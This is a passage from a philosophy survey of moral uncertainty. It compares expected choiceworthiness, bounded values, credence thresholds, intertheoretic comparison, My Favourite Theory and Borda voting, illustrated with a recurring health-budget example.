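Another remedy is to limit how large the numbers can get. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers passing every value through a function such as $100\tanh(v/100)$, which barely changes small numbers and never exceeds 100. In the health budget this turns T3's 3,000 into 100. B then scores 6.85, C scores 6.38 and A scores 4.49, so the mix wins. (Like averaging square roots, this needs a shared zero point.)

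But the bound also hides differences that should matter. In one of Baker's cases, an agent has a credence of 0.49 in a theory that assigns a value of 100,000 to the first option and 0 to the second. It has a credence of 0.51 in a theory that assigns 0 to the first option and 10,000 to the second. The first option seems clearly better, because the credences are almost equal and ten times as much is at stake on the first theory. After bounding, both large values are practically 100, so the second option has the higher expected value, about 51 compared with 49.

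Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that some problem of this kind is hard to avoid, even without any uncertainty about values. In their example, you have a ticket for one more year of happy life, and a devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them your chance of getting anything is less than one in $10^{21}$. A theory on which you should accept every swap is *reckless*, meaning that any sure thing is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. A theory on which you should stop somewhere is *timid*, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, justifies a tiny extra risk. The only other possibility is to deny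 that "better than" is transitive.

Bounded value functions are timid and have odd consequences. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, total value might be close to its upper limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost no value.

An agent that accepts these consequences can still be reckless. A theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that, under premises like Riedener's, the agent's utility function is again a weighted sum of its value functions, with every weight positive. If any of those functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, except in unusual cases where the functions cancel out. The agent is therefore reckless if it has any credence in a reckless value function. Beckstead and Thomas don't need to specify how the functions compare, because any positive weight is enough. Putting T3 on a smaller fixed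 scale would only raise the number at which it controls the decision.

So bounding each value function works only if the agent is certain that all the unbounded ones are false, which is a very strong claim. Total utilitarianism, for example, is unbounded because each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. Designers could leave such theories off the list of value functions, but they would be settling in advance a moral question that the agent was supposed to be uncertain about. Bounding the agent's own utility function instead, as in the calculation with $\tanh$, means giving up one of the theorem's premises. Baker adds that an agent might reasonably be unsure whether to bound its utility function, and the same conflict then reappears between decision rules.

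### Ignoring small credences

If the agent ignores any value function whose credence is below some threshold, such as 0.02, its choice will depend on how finely it divides up the value functions. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about discounting small probabilities, which depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. Here the threshold removes T3, and the agent chooses B. But there are many slightly different ways to measure a healthy year. If the agent replaces T2 with 54 versions of it, each with a credence of 0.01, they all fall below the threshold. Only T1 is left, and the agent chooses A.

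Beckstead and Thomas revise the idea by discounting only the extreme ends of the distribution of value, much as trimming does. Their version no longer depends on dividing the possibilities coarsely, but near the threshold a tiny change in probability still outweighs any difference in value.

One could instead exclude only the theories one knows to be false. This sounds reasonable for *Pascal's mugger*, a stranger who promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. We know the mugger is lying, even if our credence in the promise isn't exactly zero. Baker doubts that we know high-stakes moral theories to be false in the same way. Serious philosophers have defended absolutism, and it would be overconfident to claim to know that they are all wrong.

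### Accepting the result

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that fanaticism isn't a special problem for uncertainty about values. Someone who maximizes expected value under ordinary uncertainty also faces small chances of outcomes of enormous value, such as the chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They argue that the best solution in that case will probably also be the best one for uncertainty about values.

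They are right that the two problems have the same structure, but the available evidence differs. We have many reasons to think that muggers lie. By contrast, no intuition about a particular case can count against a version of T3 in which every number is a million times larger, because it ranks all options, including gambles, in the same order as the original. Baker argues that it is also about as simple and explains about as much. An agent might still give lower credence to versions with higher stakes, but if it halves its credence each time the stakes double, every version contributes equally to the expected value, and an endless series of them has no finite sum.

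Accepting fanaticism would also change what an agent does with its time. Research into high-stakes theories would become a top priority, and Baker expects that the search for ever larger infinities would lead out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism. Other rules, such as following the single most credible theory, don't have this problem. The comparison with ordinary uncertainty therefore helps only someone who already has good reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. For anyone else, fanaticism is a reason to doubt that they should. (Normalization, which gives all value functions the same spread, would stop T3 too, but it also removes real differences in stakes.)

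### When a value function can't compare the options

A value function can also disrupt the calculation without assigning any large numbers. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent that is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism. It gives the remaining 0.01% to a view that rules out weighing one person's well-being against another's. Under that view, an option is better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The agent can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing. Under utilitarianism, these options are worth 1,000,000, 1 and 0. Under the other view, saving the lives and preventing the headache are incomparable.

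To calculate an average, the agent has to give the second view some numbers. A natural method is to consider every *coherent completion*, meaning every assignment of numbers that respects the rankings the view does make. The agent then prefers an option only if it has the higher average on all of them. But one completion gives 1 to saving the lives and a trillion to preventing the headache. Preventing the headache then averages about 100 million, compared with about 1 million for saving the lives. Other completions favor saving the lives, so the agent has no preference between the two. A credence of one in 10,000 in the second view is enough to make the options incomparable overall, which is why MacAskill calls the problem *infectious*.

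They reply that the example relies on an unjustified comparison. If the second view doesn't even allow comparisons between people, there is little reason to let its numbers be a million times larger than utilitarianism's. They rescale every completion so that its values have the same variance across the options as utilitarianism's. In the completion that disagrees most with utilitarianism, the headache then gets about 1 and the lives about 0, while utilitarianism gives the reverse. Even there, the averages are 0.9999 for the lives and 0.0001 for the headache, so the lives have the higher average on every completion.

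This works because the credence in incomparability is so small. If it were 0.6, the same completion would favor the headache by 0.6 to 0.4, and the agent would again have no preference. Christian Tarsney raises another difficulty. One theory might value only pleasure, and another might value pleasure and beauty but hold the two incomparable. It seems that pleasure should matter equally in both theories, but the reply gives them no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues aren't convinced that this is a mistake, and suggest that one could instead normalize pleasure and beauty separately within the second theory.

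An agent could plausibly have high credence that two options are incomparable. For example, kicking a puppy might upset a bystander, who then works harder at a job that affects the far future for better or worse. Someone who cares impartially about all consequences, and thinks any precise probability for these effects would be arbitrary, may be unable to say whether kicking the puppy is better or worse than leaving it alone.

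*Metanormative bracketing* is a recent proposal for such cases. For each pair of options, the agent looks for groups of value functions that favor one option over the other. It keeps the groups that would no longer yield a preference if any other function were added, and sets the remaining functions aside. In the example with the headache, utilitarianism alone favors saving the lives, and adding the other view would remove that preference. So the agent follows utilitarianism, even if its credence in the other view is 0.6. The proposal's rationale is that a value function that doesn't rank two options gives no reason to choose either one.

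With three or more options, these pairwise preferences can form a cycle. The proposal therefore first rules out any option that loses to another option that also beats everything it beats. If the remaining differences in value are comparable, it then adds up each option's margins of victory, subtracts its margins of defeat, and picks the option with the highest total.

Bracketing has the same weakness as a credence threshold, since the result can depend on how one divides up the value functions. In one worked example, an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. She has 60% credence in a slightly partial form of consequentialism and 40% in virtue ethics. Bracketing permits both actions if she counts these as two views, but only one of them if she splits each view into two. It's also debatable whether incomparability amounts to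 having no reason either way, since a theory might hold that there are weighty reasons on both sides and that nothing settles which are stronger.

Bracketing does not prevent fanaticism either. The agent would not set aside T1, T2 or T3, because all three rank the health budget's options. If it combined all three by expected choiceworthiness, it would still choose C.

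## What makes two value scales comparable

In the original health budget, where T3 has a credence of 0.20, the agent's choice depends on T3's arbitrary unit. Dividing T3's row by ten changes none of T3's own verdicts, but it moves C from first place to last:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 as first written | 4.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| T3 divided by ten | 4.5 | 5.74 | 4.1 |

The agent now chooses B, although it has learned nothing and changed none of its credences.

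If we multiply T3's row by some number $k$, B scores $5.7+0.4k$ and C scores $3.5+6k$, so C beats B when $k$ is above about 0.39. This $k$ is an exchange rate between T3's unit and the unit that T1 and T2 share. None of the three functions can supply it, so if there is a right exchange rate, something else has to fix it. (The rate between T1 and T2 is just as open.)

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

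For some pairs of theories, the exchange rate seems obvious. Two utilitarians who disagree only about animals, like Susan's two views of the chimpanzee, can both use a unit of human welfare. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a world of 100 humans and 800 animals, where each animal's life has half the value of a human's if animals count at all. The world is worth 100 if animals don't count and 500 if they do. This seems right, since someone who came to believe that animals matter would think more was at stake in the world than she had realized.

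People also compare moral views in ordinary conversation, as when they say that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong and Jane considers it an abomination. A sceptic could reply that this compares only ranks, with James placing it around the 40th percentile of options and Jane around the 20th. But ranks can't explain why hedging often seems sensible. Someone who suspects that animals have rights seems to have a reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken, even if she thinks that eating it is probably slightly better. That reason depends on how wrong eating it might be.

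A rule-based theory and a utilitarian one are much harder to compare. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) describes a character, Extani, who doesn't know whether he may eat fish because he can't decide between W. D. Ross's theory and Peter Singer's. Ross's theory weighs duties such as keeping promises, while Singer's adds up well-being. Neither theory measures the badness of breaking a promise in the other's units.

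Even similar theories can be hard to compare. Prioritarianism is like utilitarianism, except that it gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. The two theories might give the same weight to benefits for the well-off, with prioritarianism giving more weight to benefits for everyone else. Or they might give the same weight to benefits for the badly off, with prioritarianism giving less weight to benefits for everyone else. The same problem comes up for T1 and T2 in the health budget.

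Brian Hedden raises a different difficulty, about total and average utilitarianism. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total well-being is worth as much as a unit of average well-being, an agent should support the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. Changing the exchange rate between the units doesn't help much, because for any fixed fall in average happiness, the total view will still dominate when the population increase is large enough and the average view when it is small enough.

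MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would accept this argument about a factual hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. That doesn't mean destroying the planet would have been less bad than it seemed. Likewise, if a comparison lets one theory dominate, that may be a reason to doubt the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but it isn't evidence that the comparison is false.

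### Verdicts that two theories share

One way to find the rate is to look for something on which two theories agree. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli both suggested this, and Sepielli made it precise. Suppose there are three options for which

$$\frac{V_1(x)-V_1(y)}{V_1(y)-V_1(z)}=\frac{V_2(x)-V_2(y)}{V_2(y)-V_2(z)}.$$

The two functions then agree about the relative sizes of these differences, and Sepielli proposed setting $V_1(x)-V_1(y)$ equal to $V_2(x)-V_2(y)$.

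But different sets of options give different exchange rates. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if we save her. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first. Suppose the utilitarian values a life at its length in years, and the prioritarian values it at the square root of that length. Saving one girl is then worth $25-16=9$ to the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}=1$ to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If Annie and Betty are 64 instead, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is $\sqrt{73}-\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. Sepielli gave up the proposal because of this objection.

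Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, makes the more modest proposal of comparing theories only within classes that share suitable principles. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues more generally that the content of theories, including the claims that explain their value assignments, should determine how we compare them. If one theory values pleasure and another values both pleasure and beauty, they presumably agree about how much pleasure matters.

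A theory with several values can also let us compare two theories that have nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who isn't sure whether pleasure, accomplishment, or both matter, but knows how he would trade them off if both did. He can use that trade-off to compare the theory that values only pleasure with the theory that values only accomplishment.

But the connections may conflict. Suppose an agent has credence in three theories, and each values two things:

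| Theory | Trade-off |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and knowledge | 1 unit of pleasure = 1 unit of knowledge |
| Knowledge and beauty | 1 unit of knowledge = 1 unit of beauty |
| Beauty and pleasure | 1 unit of beauty = 2 units of pleasure |

If each good has the same value wherever it appears, then one unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that a good keeps its value across theories only when other things are equal, and that an agent with these credences needs some further belief to explain why the value changes. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that agents need any beliefs about how theories compare. Requiring such beliefs doesn't explain what could make them true.

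Riedener also asks what could make such comparisons true. If beauty has no value, it's odd to suppose there is a fact about how valuable pleasure would have been if beauty had mattered too. Tarsney points out that we accept something similar under ordinary uncertainty. When we don't know whether a button will save five people or kill ten, we assume the value of pleasure is the same either way. Riedener replies that an ordinary moral truth explains this. If the value of pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration, what the button does can't affect it. But we can't infer from this how valuable pleasure would be if other things were valuable too. Tarsney accepts that the classes of comparable theories may be few and small.

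### One scale for every theory

MacAskill and colleagues defend a scale that doesn't depend on any agreement between theories. They think about choiceworthiness the way some philosophers think about mass. These philosophers hold that each object simply has a certain mass, which is why some objects are heavier than others. They can therefore make sense of a world exactly like ours except that everything has twice the mass. Other philosophers think that only relations such as "heavier than" are fundamental, so doubling every mass would make no difference. For MacAskill and colleagues, an option has a certain amount of choiceworthiness, and two moral theories can disagree about that amount just as two physical theories can disagree about an object's mass.

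It follows that there can be *amplified* theories, which rank all options and gambles in the same way but differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than that of strangers. Suppose she valued each family member's welfare at 5 and each stranger's at 1. She now believes that everyone counts equally. If she has concluded that family ties add no value, everyone's welfare is worth 1. If she has concluded that she should treat all people as family, everyone's is worth 5. Either way she is a utilitarian and will make the same choices, as long as she is certain. But it might be fitting for her to feel disappointed in the first case and newly connected to strangers in the second. The difference would also affect her choices if she still had some credence in a non-utilitarian theory.

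"T3" now names a family of theories, one for each $k$, and an agent that is uncertain about the rate should divide its credence in T3 among them. Suppose it splits that 0.20 evenly between a version in which C is worth 30 and one in which C is worth 3. The average $k$ is then 0.55, and C scores higher than B, 6.8 to 5.92. If the version in which C is worth 3 gets 70% of the credence instead, the average falls to 0.37 and B scores slightly higher than C.

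MacAskill and colleagues recommend that an agent decide on such a division using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments, the usual methods of ethics. They find it implausible, for instance, that a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times more under prioritarianism than under utilitarianism. It's unclear what such an intuition is based on, since amplifying a theory doesn't change its verdict about any case. Sophie's earlier beliefs give her some guidance, but an agent that has never held any of the theories would have less.

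Riedener rejects the idea that theories have absolute sizes. Suppose that two people agree about what matters and its relative importance, but one of them feels five times as strongly about all of it. Riedener thinks that this person is more emotional, and that neither is mistaken about value. Sophie's case doesn't refute him, because her two new views differ in how they relate to her old one. A refutation would need a case in which every theory was amplified at once. Tarsney raises this possibility as an objection to MacAskill and colleagues. If two agents could have the same credences in the same theories, except that all of one agent's theories were amplified, there would be infinitely many such sets of beliefs, and any agent's set would almost certainly be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues accept the possibility, but answer that the amounts of choiceworthiness that options actually have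 help determine which set of beliefs an agent has, so at least some of those beliefs will be roughly true.

### Comparisons that depend on the agent's uncertainty

Riedener defines comparisons between theories as facts about which options are better in light of the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent has 10% credence in a theory that favors $x$ over $y$ and 90% in a theory that favors $y$ over $x$. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$ given that uncertainty, then the difference between $x$ and $y$ is at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second.

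MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the order of explanation backwards. If Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% in Singer's view that she must give much of it to the poor, it seems appropriate for her to donate. But we think so because we already believe that much more is at stake on Singer's view. Riedener replies that the objection assumes we can understand the size of a difference in value before considering any choice under uncertainty. The objector would need another way to define that size, and the same objection would apply to that definition.

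Riedener also tries to explain what makes one option better than another under uncertainty. On his view, which he calls constructivism, the correct comparisons are whatever an ideally reasonable agent would reach by following norms of belief. He suggests three such norms. Suppose an agent has always valued only pleasure, then finds evidence that beauty also matters.

- *Simplicity* favors simpler sets of beliefs. It's simpler to suppose that pleasure is worth the same on both theories than that it's worth 113.27 times as much on one of them.
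- *Conservatism* favors small changes of mind. The evidence is about beauty, so the agent shouldn't revise its view of pleasure.
- *Coherence* favors beliefs that support each other. If the agent thinks it was simply insensitive to beauty, that explanation gives it no reason to think it was wrong about pleasure.

The norms can also help with pairs of theories that are harder to compare. Suppose an agent moves from valuing only pleasure toward a theory on which what matters is whether moral rules are kept or broken. Kind acts are good on both theories, so Simplicity favors giving them the same value on each. But if lying is far worse than failing to be kind on the new theory, that would make lies enormously bad, and the agent would have to believe it might have been enormously wrong about them. Conservatism therefore favors giving kindness less value on the new theory. What Coherence favors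 depends on why the agent thinks it might have been mistaken. Someone who suspects they overrated kindness because they received so little of it as a child has a reason to lower its value further.

As a result, the correct rate can differ between people who are considering the same theories. Riedener doesn't find this troubling, because what it's reasonable to believe always depends partly on prior beliefs. He also distinguishes his view from Amelia Hicks's, which lets decision-makers assign their own utilities to outcomes. If nothing else constrained their choice, someone could pick the factor of 113.27 on a whim and nobody could call it a mistake.

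The norms may still leave a lot undetermined. Riedener only sketches how to balance them when they conflict, and an agent whose designers gave it T1, T2 and T3 together has no earlier beliefs to conserve. He expects many comparisons to be only rough, but that may be enough for some decisions. In the health budget example, an agent that could rule out every $k$ below 0.39 would know to choose C over B without knowing the exact rate.

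### Carr's proposal to drop the theories

Jennifer Carr, in a 2020 paper called *Normative Uncertainty without Theories*, tries to avoid the problem altogether. Carr's agent doesn't divide its credence among moral theories. It has credences about how valuable each option really is, according to whichever value function is in fact correct. If $u$ stands for that function, whatever it may be, the score of option $x$ is

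$$\sum_{\lambda} P\big(u(x)=\lambda\big)\,\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over the values that $x$ might have. There is only one function $u$, so the agent never has to compare two theories. It is like estimating a person's height without knowing which of several tape measures is accurate.

Aboodi agrees that the sum makes sense once all the hypotheses use the same unit, but asks how an agent could justifiably arrive at such hypotheses. In a variation on the fish example, Extani stops thinking about theories. He finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of a function F1, and a lost manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends doing the same with a function F2. Extani could now divide his credence between F1 and F2 and take the average. But he has no reason to think the two functions use the same unit, so the problem remains.

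Aboodi thinks that the proposal can work for Inti, whose own intuitions conflict. Inti first assumes that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns. She gives 0 to a morally neutral act and 1 to eating the fish, which sets the unit, and on that scale she gives −1 to avoiding it. Next she assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and keeps the unit fixed. The frustration of missing a good meal is as bad as before, so avoiding the fish still gets −1, but eating it gets −6. With equal credence in the two assumptions,

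$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Eat:}\quad & 0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-6)=-2.5\\
\text{Avoid:}\quad & 0.5\times(-1)+0.5\times(-1)=-1
\end{aligned}$$

and Inti should avoid the fish. She can justify the comparison because she built both hypotheses herself, using one unit throughout.

Aboodi adds that it would make no difference if Inti thought of her two hypotheses as moral theories. This weakens the case for Carr's proposal, which may work only where comparisons between theories were already justified. It also suggests that the source of value functions matters. People who defer to experts who disagree typically face Extani's problem, and an agent that receives its value functions from separate sources seems to face it too.

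### Theories that only rank options

All these accounts assume that each theory has a unit to convert. A merely ordinal theory doesn't. Suppose that T1 ranks A above B and B above C, and that this is all it does. Keep the original numbers for T2 and T3, and assume that those two share a scale. Depending on which numbers we give T1, any option can win:

| Numbers for T1 (A, B, C) | A | B | C | Winner |
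|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | C |
| 100, 99, 0 | 45 | 47.05 | 9.5 | B |
| 100, 1, 0 | 45 | 2.95 | 9.5 | A |

An exchange rate between their units of value would be enough to compare two cardinal theories, because each theory already specifies the relative sizes of the gaps between options. A theory that only ranks options doesn't specify those sizes, and an exchange rate can't supply them. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* therefore calls comparing cardinal theories the "easy" problem, although no proposed solution to it has become standard.

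One response is to doubt that any credible moral theory is merely ordinal. Consider giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999, and bombing a school. An ordinal theory could rank these correctly, but it couldn't represent the second as slightly worse than the first and the third as vastly worse. The paper calls this absurd. It suggests that many theories that look ordinal really have *imprecise* values, much as Chile has no single latitude but stretches from about 17 to 56 degrees south. We can represent such a theory by a set of value functions. The bombing might be far worse than either donation on every function in the set, though how much worse would vary between functions.

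The same method can represent a purely ordinal theory, but the set must then include functions with gaps of every size. A decision rule that respects all of them will forbid very little, perhaps only options that are worse on some theory and better on none, so an agent that takes such a theory seriously will often get no advice.

### If no comparisons exist

Some philosophers think that cardinal theories are no better off. Edward Gracely calls comparisons between theories "essentially meaningless". John Broome likens averaging total and average well-being to averaging a distance and a speed, and thinks that most theories are incomparable in this way. James Hudson considers someone who isn't sure whether pleasure or self-realization is the only good. This person is certain that one of the two is worthless, so Hudson concludes that they can have no common measure for her. (Abel's case suggests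 a reply, since people who are unsure what matters usually also have some credence that both things do.)

Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues more generally that if a theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, its unit is arbitrary, and it's meaningless to ask whether that unit is larger than another theory's. Riedener accepts that the rankings don't determine how the units compare but points out that other facts still might. MacAskill and colleagues think the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out the comparison between two utilitarians who disagree about animals.

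If scepticism is right, an agent that still weighs theories against each other can call one option better than another only if no theory it has any credence in disagrees. In the health budget, T1 ranks the options in the opposite order to T2 and T3, so the agent couldn't rank any two of them, whatever its credences. In an extreme example from Riedener, an agent is 99% sure that all welfare matters and 1% sure that only human welfare does. It can give a million mammals long and happy lives but cause one person a hangnail, or it can spare the person and let the animals live in agony. If no comparisons between theories hold, the agent has no reason to prefer the first option in light of its uncertainty. Riedener finds this incredible and concludes that at least some comparisons must hold. The argument doesn't show which ones, and it's most convincing when the credences are this lopsided.

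Many sceptics avoid this result by recommending a different rule, My Favourite Theory, under which an agent follows whichever theory it has the highest credence in. This rule needs no comparisons and nearly always gives an answer. Riedener considers it ad hoc. Probabilities and values both normally matter to a decision, and it's hard to see why an agent should rely on probabilities alone just because the values are hard to compare. Gustafsson, who had earlier defended the rule with Olle Torpman, shows in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that following it over a sequence of choices can leave an agent with less expected moral value than the opposite choices would have, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence. The same problem affects other rules that do without comparisons, including some that count ranks like votes and some that rescale every theory to a standard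 spread.

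## Rules that need no common scale

Even if T1, T2 and T3 have no common scale, or nobody can work it out, the agent still has to spend the health budget. It can use its credences, each value function's ranking of the options, and the relative sizes of the gaps between options within each function, because none of these depends on a shared unit.

### Following the most credible theory

My Favourite Theory uses the least of this information. The agent follows T1, which has the highest credence at 0.45, and chooses A, though it is 55% sure that A is the worst of the three options.

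Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). Many people already do something similar. As Gustafsson points out, they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. Gustafsson and Torpman also argued that the rule keeps an agent consistent over a series of choices, while a similar rule, *My Favourite Option*, doesn't. Under *My Favourite Option*, the agent does whatever is most likely to be right. In the health budget, that is option C, which is best according to both T2 and T3.

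A hiring case from MacAskill and colleagues shows how My Favourite Option can go wrong. A manager has 30% credence in a view that ranks three applicants X, Y, Z from best to worst, 30% in a view that ranks them Y, Z, X, and 40% in a view that ranks them Z, X, Y. He is therefore 70% sure that Z is better than X, 60% sure that Y is better than Z, and 70% sure that X is better than Y. If he has provisionally hired X and always prefers whichever of two applicants is more likely to be better, he will pay a little to switch to Z, a little more to switch to Y, and more again to get X back. He has then paid three times to return to his original choice, which philosophers call a value pump. Under My Favourite Theory, the manager follows the 40% view throughout, so he hires Z and does not switch again.

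The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores stakes. Suppose an agent has slightly more than half its credence in one theory and the rest in another. One option is worth 5 on the favored theory and 1 on the other, and the alternative is worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the first option, which gains one unit on the favored theory and loses three on the other. Gustafsson replies that the gain and the loss are in different units. If there is no way to convert between them, nobody can say that more is at stake on the second theory.

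That answer isn't available when the theories share a unit. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, which favors the pie, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates counts too, which favors the linguine, and 10% that the welfare of all animals counts, which favors the curry. Her remaining 20% is in a view that forbids pork but allows either of the other dishes. My Favourite Theory selects the pie and My Favourite Option selects the linguine. Newberry and Ord think that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would plausibly favor the curry, since only Kira's enjoyment of one meal is at stake on the human-centered view. Three of her four views are forms of utilitarianism that could all measure value in units of human welfare,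 so it's hard to dismiss this comparison as arbitrary.

Like a credence threshold, the rule depends on how one counts theories. If someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism, then egoism is the favorite because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. In the health budget example, if T1 turned out to be two theories that define "the worst off" slightly differently, with a credence of 0.225 each, T2 would become the favorite and the agent would switch from A to C.

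Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories are versions of one theory if and only if the agent is certain it will never face a choice where they prescribe different things. MacAskill replied with the case of someone who is almost sure of prioritarianism but doesn't know how much extra weight the badly off should get. Each version of prioritarianism might have less credence than utilitarianism, and the agent would then follow utilitarianism even when all the versions imply that doing so is wrong. Gustafsson thinks this objection assumes either that we should do what is most likely to be right, which makes the agent vulnerable to the value pump, or that the versions of prioritarianism naturally belong together, in which case My Favourite Theory can treat them as one theory.

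This seems a fair reply, but the agent still has to identify the natural grouping, which can determine its choice. Tarsney has suggested following the most credible group of comparable theories, taken together. If T2 and T3 belong together, their group has a credence of 0.55, C beats B within it by 9.5 to 2.5, and the agent chooses C.

### Theories as voters

A judge named Julia is almost certain that the defendant in a murder trial is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot and kill people if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. MacAskill and colleagues give her these credences:

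| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 0.35 | convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | retrial, acquit, convict |
| A deontological theory | 0.31 | acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both select conviction. But conviction is the worst option on views that together have 65% of her credence, and she is certain that a retrial is at least second best. Neither rule accounts for this, because both use only the top option in each ranking.

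MacAskill proposes treating the problem as an election. Each theory's ranking of the options is a ballot, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory, much as countries' votes in the European Council are weighted by population. Strategic voting, a standard worry about elections, cannot arise because the agent already knows what each theory implies.

An obvious method is to compare options two at a time and pick the one that wins every contest. For Julia that is the retrial, which beats conviction by 0.65 to 0.35 and acquittal by 0.69 to 0.31. But the hiring case has no such winner, because the applicants beat each other in a cycle. Voting theorists have devised many ways to break these cycles. For example, the Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst defeat is the smallest. In the hiring case that is Z, which seems right.

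MacAskill and colleagues reject this class of methods because of how they behave when credences change. In their example, a military commander has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb a munitions factory, go in as she is, or go in heavily armed.

| View | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | hospital, factory, as is, armed | 5/16 | 5/20 |
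| Partial consequentialism | armed, hospital, factory, as is | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | armed, hospital, as is, factory | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | factory, as is, armed, hospital | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Strict non-consequentialism | as is, armed, factory, hospital | 1/16 | 5/20 |

At first the Simpson–Kramer method selects going in heavily armed. Then the commander hears a good argument for the strict view and raises her credence in it, lowering her credence in the other views proportionally. The method now selects bombing the factory, even though bombing is worse than going in armed according to the strict view. Hervé Moulin proved that this kind of reversal can occur under every method that always selects the option that beats each of the others in pairwise contests, when there is one.

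### Borda voting

The *Borda Rule* avoids the problem. With three options, each theory gives two points to its best option, one to the next and none to the worst, and the agent weights the points by credence. (More generally, an option scores the number of options below it minus the number above it, which deals with ties and gives the same order here.) Julia's retrial wins with 1.34 points, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction. For the health budget:

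| Value function | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: the worst off now come first | 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| T2: total healthy years | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| T3: future people count equally | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted score | | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

C wins, and no change to T3's unit can affect this.

The mix, B, can never win outright under the Borda Rule. T1's ranking is the exact reverse of the other two, so B scores 1.0 whatever the credences are, and either A or C scores at least as much. MacAskill and colleagues disagree with some people's expectation that an agent torn between opposite rankings would favor the middle option. They argue that this is a kind of risk aversion, and that an agent that is risk-neutral when it has cardinal information should also be risk-neutral when it has only ranks. Their case for the Borda Rule depends on that neutrality. H. P. Young proved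 that, among methods that award points by position, only Borda's always declares all the options tied when the agent thinks that, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be better.

In the health budget, though, the agent knows more than how each theory ranks the options. On T1, B is eight tenths of the way from worst to best, but a Borda count would give the same result if B were only one tenth of the way. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend the rule only for merely ordinal theories. Their example is Kant's ethics, on which murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no fact about which gap is larger.

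### Arrow's theorem and added options

Newberry and Ord note that every voting method has at least one serious theoretical defect. The best-known result of this kind is Kenneth Arrow's. Applied to theories, it concerns rules that turn several theories' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of the theories' rankings.
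- If every theory ranks $x$ above $y$, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each theory ranks $x$ against $y$. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- No theory is a dictator, meaning one whose preferences always prevail whatever the others are.

Weighting the theories by credence doesn't avoid the theorem, which holds even when some voters count more than others. For any fixed credences, an agent has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Pairwise majority voting gives up transitivity, as in the hiring case. My Favourite Theory makes one theory a dictator, although this is less alarming than in politics because new evidence can change which theory has that role.

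The Borda Rule violates independence even in ordinary cases. Suppose the health budget has a fourth option, A−, which is the same as A except that someone wastes a little of the money. A− is slightly worse than A on all three value functions, so no sensible agent would choose it. T1 now ranks the options A, A−, B, C, and the other two functions rank them C, B, A, A−. With three points for first place, A scores 1.9, C 1.65, B 1.55 and A− 0.9. A now wins, though no function has changed its ranking of A, B and C.

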